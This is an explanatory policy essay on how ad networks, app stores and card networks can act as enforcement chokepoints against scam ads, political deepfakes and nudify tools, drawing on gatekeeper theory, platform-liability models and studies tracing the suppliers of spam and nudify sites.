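# Ad networks, app stores and payment processors as points of control over AI-generated content

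## What ad networks, app stores and payment processors control

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Most people come across synthetic media, and the tools that make it, through a few companies. They see an ad on Facebook or Instagram, or they search Apple's or Google's app store, and if the tool costs money they usually pay by card. Ad networks, app stores and payment companies are distribution intermediaries, meaning they carry, list or take payment for content and tools that other people make. They all have rules that apply to synthetic media, and they can refuse service to anyone who breaks them.

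The power of ad networks, app stores and payment processors over AI-generated content attracts attention because few companies hold it. A chokepoint is a service that many actors need and few companies supply, so refusing it can stop an activity. There are many AI image tools, but only two big phone app stores and two card networks that most online sellers in the West depend on. Refusal may still fail if the activity moves to another service, which is called displacement. The effect of refusal also depends largely on what each company can see and withhold.

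Most of the evidence concerns sexual deepfakes, scam ads and political ads. Sexual deepfakes show a real person nude or in a sexual act without their consent. Many come from nudify tools, apps or websites that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The maker of a nudify tool may need ad networks to advertise it, app stores to get it onto phones and payment processors to charge for it.

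Scam ads with faked public figures depend mostly on the ad network. *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a US group that investigates large technology companies, describes one from spring 2025. In it, a doctored video of President Trump promised every American a $5,000 stimulus check, and the ad sent viewers to a website to claim the money. The advertiser targeted people over 65, spent at most $3,000, and reached an estimated audience of more than a million of them.

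Political ads are difficult for ad networks to handle because much of what campaigns do with AI is lawful. Networks usually require an AI disclosure label, a notice that AI made or altered the ad. Meta requires one when a political ad shows a real person saying something they did not say.

### How an ad runs

An advertiser opens an account with an ad network, uploads the ad, chooses an audience and sets a budget. Anyone who wants to run political ads in the United States on Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram, must also send Meta an official ID and a US mailing address.

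Ad review is the set of automated and human checks an ad goes through before and while it runs. *Facebook Explains Its Ad Review Process To Provide More Transparency* (Megwai, 2021) reported Facebook's May 2021 statement that it aimed to check every ad before it went live, mainly with software. Staff built and trained the software and, according to the company as quoted by Social Media Today, reviewed some ads by hand. A personal blog post that restates Meta's help text, *To use Meta Ads, We going to know the ad review process*, adds that the system checks the images, text, targeting and landing page (the website behind the ad), and finishes most reviews within 24 hours. The blog is a weak source, but its outline fits Meta's own account. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta described experiments with more advanced AI in enforcement, partly to stop more scams, while people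 continue to write the policies.

An approved ad then enters an auction. Each time a user's screen has a free slot, the network's software adjusts the bids for how likely that user is to respond and shows the winning ad. Users can hide or report ads. Meta handles reports with software and human reviewers, and the software decides alone when it can analyse the content. Meta can remove a single ad or disable the whole account, and an account can stay active after many removals.

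An ad network sees the ad, the targeting, the paying account and the landing page as it stood at review. It sees much less of what happens after a user clicks through to someone else's website. It can withhold reach, which matters a great deal to a scammer who needs to reach large numbers of strangers, and less to a tool whose users already know about it.

### What ad archives keep

Ad archives, such as Meta's Ad Library and Google's Ads Transparency Center, are public databases of ads that a platform has run. Meta keeps US ads on "social issues, elections or politics" for seven years, with their content, payer, cost and reach. The Tech Transparency Project explains that other ads disappear from the archive once they stop running.

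Political ads are treated differently from commercial ads because of the 2016 US election. Meta began checking the identity of political advertisers after revelations that Russia had used Facebook and Instagram ads to interfere in that election. The long record of political ads serves the same purpose by letting reporters and researchers see, after a vote, who paid for which ads.

A scam ad that runs in the political category, as the fake stimulus ad did, stays in Meta's archive for seven years. An ad for a nudify tool counts as ordinary commerce, so researchers have to catch it while it is live. The archive has gaps even for political ads. It marks ads that Meta removed, but readers can't always work out when Meta removed them. It also holds only ads that ran, so outsiders can't count the ads that Meta's review stopped or calculate what share of bad ads the review catches.

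### How an app reaches a phone

A developer registers an account with the store and submits the app for review. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* state that experts review every app and that Apple scans each one for malware. The developer must give reviewers full access, including a working login, and keep the app's online services running during the review. The guidelines forbid hidden or undocumented features and require the developer to describe each new feature specifically.

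Generative AI strains this arrangement because the same app can produce a holiday photo or a fake nude, depending on what the user types. Google has responded by testing apps again after launch. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), a Google executive wrote that Google Play "actively and repeatedly" tests apps for controls against non-consensual intimate imagery. Developers must give reviewers access to AI features that are paywalled or available only in certain countries, which reviewers might otherwise never see. Google also advises developers to keep records of how their apps handled requests to undress someone.

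Besides deciding which apps to admit, app stores influence which ones people find. The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* describes how both stores suggest search terms as the user types and sell placement among the results. Apple chooses ads by their relevance to the search and by what advertisers bid, while Google Play matches them to keywords that advertisers select. Age ratings affect who can download an app under parental controls. Apple relies on developers to answer its rating questions honestly, and Google told the Tech Transparency Project that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play.

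If an app sells a subscription through the store's own payment system, the store collects the money and keeps a commission. This makes it a payment company as well, and the only intermediary that can see both the product and the sale. It can withhold the listing, search placement, income and developer account. Google combines several of these penalties. According to Aquino, an app that Google suspends over non-consensual imagery also loses access to monetization and advertising across its platforms. Neither store can take down a website, though, and Apple's guidelines point rejected developers to the open internet.

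### How a card payment works

When someone buys a subscription on a website, the website is the merchant. A payment processor, such as Stripe, takes the card details and passes them to the acquirer, the bank that gives the merchant access to card payments. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, routes the request to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card and approves or declines the payment. The money then moves in the opposite direction, and several of these companies deduct a fee.

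A card network normally has no direct relationship with merchants, so it governs them through their banks, known as acquirers. Mastercard (2025) makes the acquirer responsible for each merchant's compliance. When Mastercard learns of a breach, it can notify and penalise the acquirer, which must promptly make the merchant stop.

Under Mastercard's rule 5.12.7, on illegal or "brand-damaging" sales, the acquirer faces a penalty of USD 200,000 for each offending merchant. If the acquirer can prove that the breach began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, the penalty is USD 2,500 a day instead. The daily rate reaches USD 200,000 at 80 days, so it is in effect a discount for breaches that Mastercard catches early. The general schedule in the same rulebook has a maximum of USD 25,000 for a first violation.

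An acquirer can try to recover a USD 200,000 fine from the merchant, and Mastercard lets it hold back some of the merchant's takings as a reserve if their contract allows it. But an acquirer that earned 0.5% on a merchant's sales would need USD 40 million of sales to earn back the fine. For a small seller of questionable images, closing the account is simpler and makes more sense. Mastercard may also list the merchant on MATCH Pro, a database that acquirers check before taking on new merchants, so that other acquirers can see the problem.

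A dispute over adult games in the summer of 2025 gave a rare view of how the chain works. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*, Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restriction. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) includes a response from Valve, which runs the game store Steam. Valve said Mastercard had spoken to the processors and their acquiring banks but not to Valve, despite its request for direct contact. It said the processors had then rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing rule 5.12.7. Both accounts can be true, because a network can shape what a shop sells without naming a product. The banks below it carry the risk and tend to read a vague rule cautiously.

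The weakness of payment companies as a point of control is that they may not know what a merchant sells. Visa acknowledges in *Combatting illegal activity* that it cannot see the specific goods or services in each transaction. A processor knows what business the merchant declared, but that declaration may be false. According to *How to Get Started*, a guide by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Stripe had been processing payments for a nudify tool that presented itself as another business, and shut the account once Bellingcat made contact.

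Mastercard has since tightened the checks. LegitScript, which sells merchant monitoring, says in its *FAQ* (2025) that new rules require a scan of a merchant's website before its first transaction and monitoring of members-only areas. Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* (2026) reports that acquirers now have 72 hours to investigate suspected scam merchants. A payment company can stop a merchant from accepting cards, which hurts any business that depends on subscriptions, but it cannot stop the merchant from asking for cryptocurrency.

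Card payments for in-app purchases go to Apple or Google rather than directly to the app's maker. Mastercard requires platforms that sell on behalf of others to identify their sellers and keep checking that the sellers' business is legal and meets Mastercard's standards. App stores seem to fit that description, in which case Mastercard is relying on the store's own review.

### The written rules on sexual deepfakes

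Google Play has the most explicit rules of the four companies. Its *Developer Program Policy* (2026) bars any app that claims to remove a person's clothes or show what is under them, even if the developer presents it as a joke or entertainment. The policy separately bars non-consensual sexual content made with deepfake technology. A companion policy makes developers responsible for what their generative AI apps produce, and its examples of forbidden output include sexual deepfakes, recordings of real people that facilitate scams, and demonstrably deceptive election content. The companion policy does not cover apps that only host AI content, such as a social network with no generator of its own. Google also acts against an app that advertises a nudify feature on any platform, whether or not the feature exists.

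Apple's rules are broader and vaguer. Guideline 1.1 excludes "overtly sexual or pornographic material" along with anything "just plain creepy". Guideline 1.2 requires apps with user-generated content to filter it, take reports and block abusive users, and it excludes apps that people use mainly for pornography or for the "objectification of real people". Neither guideline mentions deepfakes. In June 2026 Apple added a procedure to guideline 1.2, which MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes. When Apple finds violating content, the developer must remove it and submit a plan for improvement, and Apple can remove the app until it improves. Apple can also remove an app immediately for egregious or repeated violations. The vague wording gives Apple wide discretion, but it makes it harder for outsiders to prove that Apple has ignored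 its own rules.

Visa prohibits the use of its network to buy content that depicts nonconsensual sexual behavior or child sexual abuse, including computer-generated content. The rules that support this ban apply to declared sellers of adult material. Visa (2023) puts online adult content in its highest risk tier, so an acquirer must get Visa's approval before taking on a merchant that sells it, register the merchant, and certify every year that the merchant complies. The merchant must verify the age and consent of everyone depicted and resolve complaints within five business days. Mastercard announced similar duties in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, with a limit of seven business days for complaints.

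These duties suit a website that publishes finished videos but are hard to apply to a nudify tool, because the customer supplies the photo, the person in it has no dealings with the merchant, and the merchant may well have registered as a photo editor. It is also unclear whether the wording "nonconsensual sexual behavior" covers a fake nude of someone who was only standing in a street.

Mastercard's June 2025 rulebook prohibited the sale of images of nonconsensual sexual behavior but did not mention AI. In the June 2026 edition, Mastercard (2026) covers images whether "captured from life, digitally altered, or generated by artificial intelligence", and adds "the unauthorized synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness" to its examples of patently offensive material. The rule applies to services as well as products, so it can cover both the images and the tools that generate them. The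 fines did not change. The phrase about likeness is not limited to sexual depictions, so Mastercard has to decide how broadly to apply it.

### Model developers and governments

Model developers and governments could also exercise control. Model developers can act earliest, by building systems that refuse to make sexual deepfakes, and their choices affect every app that rents their model. The developer of one app that undressed a test photo told the Tech Transparency Project that the images came from xAI's Grok and that he had not known Grok could produce them. But a developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, cannot cut off access to it. Governments can make the conduct a crime and compel companies to act, but their reach stops at the border, and US law shields online services from most liability for other people's content (Section 230). In practice,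 governments often work through the intermediaries. Visa describes a case in which police in the Asia-Pacific region passed on intelligence about a merchant that dealt in nonconsensual adult content, and Visa told the merchant's acquirers to bring it into compliance or cut it off.

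## Theory: when a third party can enforce a rule

When police told Visa about a merchant that dealt in nonconsensual content, they were relying on Visa's ability to withhold a service the merchant needed. Legal scholars call a company in that position a gatekeeper. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of a wrong but could have prevented it. The examples were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire unauthorised immigrants. Kraakman called such penalties gatekeeper liability.

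Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for it:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to police the misconduct.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and wherever else they could go.
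- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper. Scam ads fit the first condition well because the scammer is often anonymous and abroad. Sexual deepfakes often fit it too. Political ads fit it poorly because the campaign has given the ad network its name and address and may have broken no law.

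Even when the conditions hold, gatekeeper liability has to work better than pursuing the wrongdoer alone. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that, for corporate fraud, it is worth adding to direct liability only if it deters at lower cost than the alternatives. That is hard to prove. Online, though, direct enforcement is unusually weak, and MacCarthy's *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (2010) reports that some scholars defend using intermediaries as the least expensive option governments have.

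Kraakman also distinguished between gatekeepers that act as bouncers, turning people away on simple grounds, and those that act as chaperones, with a long relationship with a client that lets them watch and influence what the client does. Ad review is mostly like a bouncer, while an app store that keeps testing an app after launch is closer to a chaperone.

### Enforcement by private agreement

Kraakman was writing about duties that the law imposes, but much of the enforcement by internet companies comes from private agreements that governments have encouraged. Tusikov studied this enforcement in *Chokepoints* (2016) through 90 interviews with officials, companies and civil society groups in four countries. In January 2012, online protests helped defeat the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill that would have given copyright and trademark owners more power over websites. Tusikov found that large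 internet and payment companies adopted much of the bill anyway, through eight such agreements.

The payment agreements are the closest precedent for AI content. Bannerman (2019) describes several in a review of *Chokepoints*. Card companies and PayPal agreed to stop serving sites that distributed child sexual abuse material, in a UK scheme from 1996 and a US one from 2006. A 2005 agreement covered illegal tobacco sales, and by 2009 the UK had one on counterfeit goods. The payment companies were reluctant until the City of London Police threatened them with money-laundering charges. They then cut off sites without a court order.

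So a government can get enforcement without passing a law, and because the companies operate internationally, that enforcement can reach beyond its borders. But nobody has to prove the accusation. Bannerman notes that marketplaces in these schemes also removed legitimate products because they couldn't reliably tell them from fakes. Tusikov's interviews are good evidence of how the agreements came about, but much weaker evidence that counterfeiting fell.

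### What economists' models add

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that users join for free and that charges firms a fixed price for each interaction with a user, such as showing an ad. Some firms are safe and others are harmful. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction, but they injure users more often, and the injury outweighs the gain. The platform chooses how much to spend on checks that catch a share of the harmful firms, and each increase in that share costs more than the last.

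A harmful firm that stays on the platform pays it a price, p, but exposes it to expected damages of θ × w, where θ is the probability that the firm harms the user and w is the damages the platform must then pay. The platform gains from blocking the firm only if θ × w is greater than p. If harmful firms have no money that a court can reach and the platform owes nothing, the platform does no checking. If the firms have to pay for enough of the harm, platform liability is unnecessary, because the platform can set a price that safe firms will pay and harmful ones won't.

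Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ad is worth $200 to a safe firm and $300 to a scammer. Either firm's ad may cause $1,000 of harm, with a 10% chance for the safe firm and a 50% chance for the scammer. No court can reach the scammer. The platform charges $200, the most a safe firm will pay. Each scam ad does $500 of expected harm for a $300 gain, so society loses $200. If the platform owes $300 in damages when harm occurs, a scam ad brings in $200 and costs it $150 on average, so it won't check. Checking can save the platform money only if damages exceed $400. At $800, the platform loses $200 on each scam ad, the same amount society loses. At the full $1,000, it loses $300 and, by Hua and Spier's measure, spends too much on checks.

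The result that a platform should pay less than the full harm depends on a debatable assumption. Hua and Spier weigh everyone's gains equally, so they count the $100 that the scammer keeps after paying for the ad as a benefit lost through blocking. If the scammer's profit is excluded, the best level of damages in this example rises to the full $1,000.

Hua and Spier also considered shops, where users choose whether to buy. Wary buyers pay less, which reduces what the platform can charge sellers, so the platform has a reason to check sellers even without liability. If buyers can see how well it checks and take all of the harm into account, liability is unnecessary and may make things worse. App stores resemble these shops, but the argument fails for nudify tools, which harm the person in the photo rather than the buyer, so the harm doesn't make the buyer pay less. When the victims are bystanders,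 Hua and Spier get the same results for shops as for ads, and there is again a case for liability. The paper has no data, so it can show the direction of an incentive but not its strength.

### Four tests

These theories suggest four tests of whether an intermediary can enforce a rule on AI-generated content: whether a few firms dominate its market, whether it can see violations, whether it has an incentive to act, and whether it is hard to replace.

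**Concentration** means how few companies supply the service. App stores are the most concentrated of the three. Guggenberger (2023), in *Moderating Monopolies*, counts two that matter in the United States, Apple's and Google's. Card networks are similarly concentrated, but the many banks and processors below them are not. In advertising, Meta and Google reach very large audiences, but an advertiser they reject can try smaller networks.

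**Ability to see the violation** is highest for app stores, which can test the app itself, though their tests may miss the request that produces a harmful image. An ad network sees the whole ad and should be able to spot a famous face in a fake investment pitch fairly easily, but it will find it harder to tell from an ad for a photo editor that the product undresses people. Payment companies see least, because they see the sale but not the goods. EFF (2020), the digital rights group, adds that Visa and Mastercard lack the skills to judge sexual content even when they look at it.

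Ad networks seem to have the weakest **incentive to act**. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. But an ad network makes money when scammers buy its ads, and an app store earns commission on a nudify app's subscriptions. Acquirers earn fees too, but Mastercard's fines can far exceed them. Companies may also have commercial reasons to moderate content. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) models moderation as a way to please and attract users, and contrasts this with earlier work in which platforms moderate to attract advertisers who care what appears beside their ads.

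A third party that can detect a violation may still not want to act on it, as PayPal's record shows. Tusikov (2019), in *Defunding Hate*, found that PayPal collected detailed data on its users and could close any account at any time. Yet it waited until after the violent white supremacist march in Charlottesville in 2017 to drop 34 organisations that a civil rights group had labelled hate groups. It also banned Gab, a social network popular with white supremacists, fourteen months later than Google's app store did, though Gab was not hard to find. Tusikov relied on public cases and acknowledged that PayPal may have removed others quietly.

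**Difficulty of substitution** is how hard it is for a blocked person to manage without the service altogether. Concentration alone doesn't make a service hard to replace. There are only two big app stores, yet a nudify tool that both reject can run as a website, which customers can open on the same phone. Payments are harder to replace. Tusikov found that users may struggle to find a workable alternative once Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all refuse them. They can still accept cryptocurrency, but they lose customers who don't use it. A scammer whom an ad network rejects can post for free or send messages, but will find it harder to reach a million strangers in a week. Third-party enforcement fails where there is no company in the middle. Zittrain described that problem in 2006, when newer file-sharing systems no longer had a central website to shut down, and open-weight models running on people's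 own computers present it again.

No intermediary is strong on all of these tests. App stores can see a lot but are easy to do without, while payment companies see little but are hard to avoid. Ad networks see a fair amount and offer reach that is hard to replace, but their main weakness is a weak incentive to enforce rules.

### When blocking an ad pays

The following example, invented for this reference along with its figures, expresses that incentive as a formula. An ad earns the platform r. If the platform blocks an honest advertiser, it loses r and future business worth K. If it runs a fraudulent ad, it keeps r but loses L, which may include fines, refunds and complaints. The platform believes the probability that the ad is fraudulent is q.

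Running the ad is worth r − qL on average. Blocking it is worth −(1 − q)K, the expected loss of an honest customer's future business. Blocking is therefore the better choice only when

q > (r + K) / (L + K).

Suppose r is $100, K is $900 and L is $150. The threshold is 1,000 / 1,050, or about 95%. If the platform thinks an ad is 90% likely to be a fraud, running it loses $35 on average and blocking it loses $90, so a platform that cares only about money runs it. If L rises to $1,000, the threshold falls to about 53%. If L is less than r, the threshold is above 100% and such a platform should never block anything. Leaked records show the threshold that Meta actually used, which is discussed with the evidence on its revenue.

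The same formula explains why a bank may behave so differently. Suppose an acquirer earns $5,000 from a small merchant now, expects $15,000 later, and faces a $200,000 fine from Mastercard if the merchant sells forbidden images. If Mastercard is certain to find out, the acquirer's threshold is about 9%. With only a one-in-twenty chance of detection, the expected cost L falls to $10,000 and the threshold rises to 80%, so the fine has little effect.

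The formula leaves out the harm a scandal can do to a platform's reputation, which can far exceed the cost of one ad, and the possibility that users who lose money may leave. Both effects could be included in L, but they are hard to measure and tend to come all at once, after a news story. The formula also gives the platform only two choices, but in practice a platform can demand identification, limit an ad's reach or charge a suspicious advertiser more. Hua and Spier rule out that last option in their model, and note that a platform able to charge detected bad actors extra would have more reason to keep them.

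The formula's biggest omission is that it takes q as given, although the platform chooses how carefully to review ads. A platform that spends little on review will be unsure about most ads, and under a 95% threshold it runs the ads it is unsure about. The law can encourage platforms to review less. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. CompuServe, an online service, won in 1991 because the court wrongly believed that it could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995, a New York court held its rival Prodigy to a publisher's stricter standard because Prodigy did screen messages. Together, the rulings gave online services a reason to stop screening. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling the next year with Section 230, which, as *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) explains, also protects companies that choose to filter. In Europe, platforms can escape liability for illegal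 content they don't know about. Hua and Spier quote a warning from Lefouili and Madio's *The economics of platform liability* (2022) that this creates "perverse incentives for platforms not to monitor online activity".

### Does liability make intermediaries block too much?

A very high L may make a platform far too strict. With r and K as before and L at $10,000, the threshold falls to about 9%. Among ads just above that line, the platform would block about ten honest ones for each fraud. Lawyers call this collateral censorship, in which an intermediary removes lawful material to protect itself and the speaker bears the loss. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's 2002 argument that strict liability, which applies even when the company was careful, would deter too much if courts imposed it on online gatekeepers. Payment companies already tend to be too strict without such a law.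 Tusikov's *Censoring sex* describes a pattern of US payment platforms refusing service to publishers of legal sexual content.

Hua and Spier address over-blocking by extending their model so that checks sometimes block safe firms by mistake. They found that the best level of liability stays the same or goes up. A mistaken block costs the platform a paying customer, so the risk of mistakes makes it check less, and it may take more liability to get the right amount of checking. In the earlier example, with damages at $800, blocking a safe ad costs the platform $120 on average but costs society only $100, so the platform is already a little too reluctant to check. In *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), Spier and Van Loo argue more broadly that lawmakers were wrong to assume that liability must chill innovation and access.

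I think the reply works better for scam ads than for the other cases, because it depends on who loses when a safe firm disappears.

In the model, the platform charges safe firms the full value of their ads, so it bears the whole loss when it blocks a safe firm. Real advertisers usually gain more than they pay. If an honest shop would have made $500 from a $200 ad, a wrongful block costs the shop $300, and the platform bears none of that loss. A small merchant that can no longer accept card payments may lose its whole business, while its bank loses a modest fee. Blocking a political ad also keeps the public from hearing its message, a loss that prices don't reflect.

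Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the frauds it misses, so it would have less reason to block doubtful cases. But someone has to define reasonable care, and Hua and Spier doubt that regulators could set uniform safety standards for platforms that differ so much and change so quickly.

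## Tracing who supplies the makers of sexual deepfakes

Researchers can apply two of those tests, concentration and difficulty of substitution, by tracing a business's suppliers. They list every service the business needs to reach customers and collect money, identify the company that provides each one, and look for the service that has the fewest suppliers and takes the longest to replace. The method comes from research on email spam, and several groups have since used parts of it to study nudify tools.

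### The spam study

Most anti-spam work around 2010 went into filtering email, but *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) studied spam as a business. The researchers gathered nearly a billion links from three months of spam. Their software visited the websites, grouped those with near-identical pages, and picked out shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software. These shops used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 sales programs. A program typically ran the shop, the payments and the delivery, and paid independent spammers a 30 to 50% commission on the sales they brought in.

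Public records show who hosts a website but not its acquirer, the bank that takes its payments. To identify the acquirers, the researchers tried to buy 120 products with prepaid Visa cards, and the card issuer gave them the record of each transaction, including the acquirer. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, which went through 13 acquirers. Three of the 13 served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam, and one bank in Azerbaijan served the programs behind over 60%.

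The 95% is a share of the spam, not of the money. It is also based on the assumption that every website in a program used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

Domain registration was also concentrated. One Russian registrar, a company that sells web domains, had registered almost 40% of the domains in the spam. But Levchenko and colleagues measured the damage from losing a supplier as the cost of a replacement plus the sales lost while finding it. By that measure, losing a domain or web host did little damage, because a domain cost less than a dollar in bulk, and thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers could serve the pages. Getting a new merchant account took days or weeks, because the bank, the card network and the processor all had to approve it. There were thousands of banks, but few would knowingly take this kind of business.

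The bank also held some of the seller's money. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), banks that served risky merchants commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A program with sales of $1 million a month could have had $600,000 held at its bank when its account closed, and might have lost all of it.

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers. They proposed that banks issuing cards to Americans refuse certain online payments to acquirers on a blacklist. A modest number of test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts.

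### Later tests of the spam finding

When *Click Trajectories* came out, hardly anyone had tried to stop spam through the banks, but within a year brand owners were trying it. McCoy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Click Trajectories*, followed 40 programs over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints by brand owners. A brand owner would buy a fake of its own product and report the sale to the card network, which traced the acquirer and demanded action.

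In November 2011 a large software maker began complaining systematically. Programs selling counterfeit software had relied on four banks, three of which dropped out of the data. The programs spread across eleven new banks, and many more of the researchers' orders failed. McCoy and colleagues describe the effect on card sales of counterfeit software as "decimation". Complaints about medicines were less thorough and did less damage, although some programs closed and others switched to riskier ways of taking payment.

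The software result probably slightly overstates how well the method works. One of the three lost banks was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis at about the same time, unrelated to the complaints. Some programs had also become good at spotting test buyers, so a failed order did not always mean that the seller had no bank. Even so, I don't see how a bank failure alone could explain the whole collapse.

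PayPal provided another test in 2015, when it worked with Karami, Park and McCoy against services that rent out attacks to knock websites offline. Researchers posed as customers to find the services' PayPal accounts, and PayPal seized them. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, later analysed the leaked records of one such service, which had earned over $597,000 in two years. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that the service's revenue peaked at over $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month on record. PayPal was the main way its customers paid, and losing it seems to have cost the service about half its income, though this is only one service with nothing to compare it to.

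### A map of what nudify tools need

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the equivalent list of services for sexual deepfakes. It draws on more than a hundred sources, including research papers, journalism and state laws, and includes only technologies that several sources documented. The list has eleven kinds of technology in five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
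|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; the apps and websites through which people use the models |
| Distribution | Channels such as social networks and dedicated deepfake sites |
| Discovery | Communities of deepfake makers; search engines; ad platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms that host code and models; critical service providers, such as hosting and sign-in services |
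| Payment | Payment processors, for cards and cryptocurrency |

The map helps show what a policy leaves out. Ding and colleagues read 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes. Only five explicitly deal with technology companies, and none of those five covers payment firms. They also knew of no study that had identified the AI models that nudify apps run on. But the map lacks the two things that made the spam study valuable, a count of the suppliers in each category and an estimate of how long it would take to replace one.

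### Visitors and revenue

In *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, Lakatos (2023) counted over 24 million visitors in one month to 34 providers of synthetic nudes. In July 2025 Lakatos and Alexios Mantzarlis published a larger study in Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. They reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand, inspected their source code and took traffic data from outside services. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, they found that the sites together had 18.5 million visitors a month and revenue of up to $36 million a year.

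Nobody outside a nudify business can see its accounts, so an estimate of this kind has to start from traffic, assume that some share of visitors pay, and multiply by a typical price. Traffic services can estimate visitors and prices are public, but the paying share is close to a guess. Revenue of $36 million a year is $3 million a month, or about 16 cents per visitor. If the average customer spends $10 a month, about one visitor in 60 has to pay. If only one in 120 does, annual revenue drops to $18 million. The $36 million figure is good enough to show that this is a real industry, but I wouldn't use it for much more.

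The largest survey came a year later from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that works on online harms, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 websites, which together drew over 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The busiest site drew 9 million a month.

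The figures of 24 million, 18.5 million and 40 million don't show a trend because the three samples differ too much. ISD included face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors presumably had innocent purposes. A person who visits several sites may also be counted several times. Better evidence on growth comes from following the same sites over time. Indicator (2025) found that ten of the leading sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. By that measure, the trade was steady despite a year of lawsuits and press coverage.

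### Hosting, sign-in and the operators

Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of their 85 sites. Cloudflare speeds up websites and shields them from attack. Google's sign-in service let people log in to 53 of the sites with a Google account. In ISD's larger sample, Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites and Vercel, a web hosting company, served another 28. One registrar, Namecheap, had registered 65 of the domains.

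ISD concludes that a few infrastructure companies could disrupt much of the trade, but adds that operators could move quickly to other providers. The spam study gives a reason to stress that caveat, since spammers had already lost many ordinary hosts by 2010 and rented from companies that ignored complaints. Nudify operators mostly use the same suppliers as any other small web business, apparently because those suppliers have not turned them away. Cloudflare's 58% share reflects the operators' choices and is little evidence of whether they could manage without it. Google's sign-in is even easier to replace, since a site can ask for an email address and a password instead.

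ISD's evidence on operators is more encouraging for enforcement. It examined 28 of the busier sites by hand for signs of common ownership, such as identical site icons, shared contact addresses and matching terms of service. Matching icons alone pointed to at least 12 groups of sites. Some of the other signs are weaker, because unrelated customers of a large host can share a server address. Still, there are clearly fewer operators than websites, as there were with the 45 spam programs. An investigator who identifies one operator can therefore go after several sites at once, but an operator with several sites loses less when one goes down.

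The companies behind sexual deepfake sites are hard to identify. Privacy services hid the registered owner of 144 of the 181 domains. ISD could name only 14 companies, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. It found none registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership.

ISD also looked at how people reach the ten busiest sites, which had 161 million visits in three months. About 52% of the visits were direct, meaning the person typed the address or had saved it, and 25% came from search engines. Links on other websites brought 16%, social media 3.6% and display ads 2.7%. Ad networks look like a minor source of visitors by these figures, even though Meta ran thousands of nudify ads in 2025. The figures probably understate advertising's role, since someone who discovers a site through an ad may come back directly for months. But most of these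 sites' traffic would continue for a while after an ad ban.

### How customers pay, and how operators hide it

Nudify sites usually give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions. ISD found prices as low as $1 an image, with subscriptions mostly between $10 and $20 a month. Many operators also pay commission to people who send them customers, much as the spam programs did. One advertises commissions of up to 40% and claims to have paid out $2.6 million. If that were true, those referrals alone would have produced at least $6.5 million in sales. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* reports that a prominent service claimed the same amount, which Graphika could not verify.

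ISD scanned the 181 sites and detected the payment processors Square on 39, Stripe on 27 and PayPal on 20. This is much weaker evidence than a test purchase, because the scan mostly detected names and logos, which operators can display to look trustworthy, and ISD did not check that the accounts worked. Its researchers also followed the checkout on the 28 sites they examined by hand and found card payments that passed through cryptocurrency firms. The customer saw a normal card form, and the operator received cryptocurrency.

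Other operators hide what they are selling. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced four linked nudify services that had used or tried to use more than a dozen payment providers. The services sent buyers through front shops that appeared to sell something harmless, or to accounts in other people's names, so the sales looked ordinary to the payment companies.

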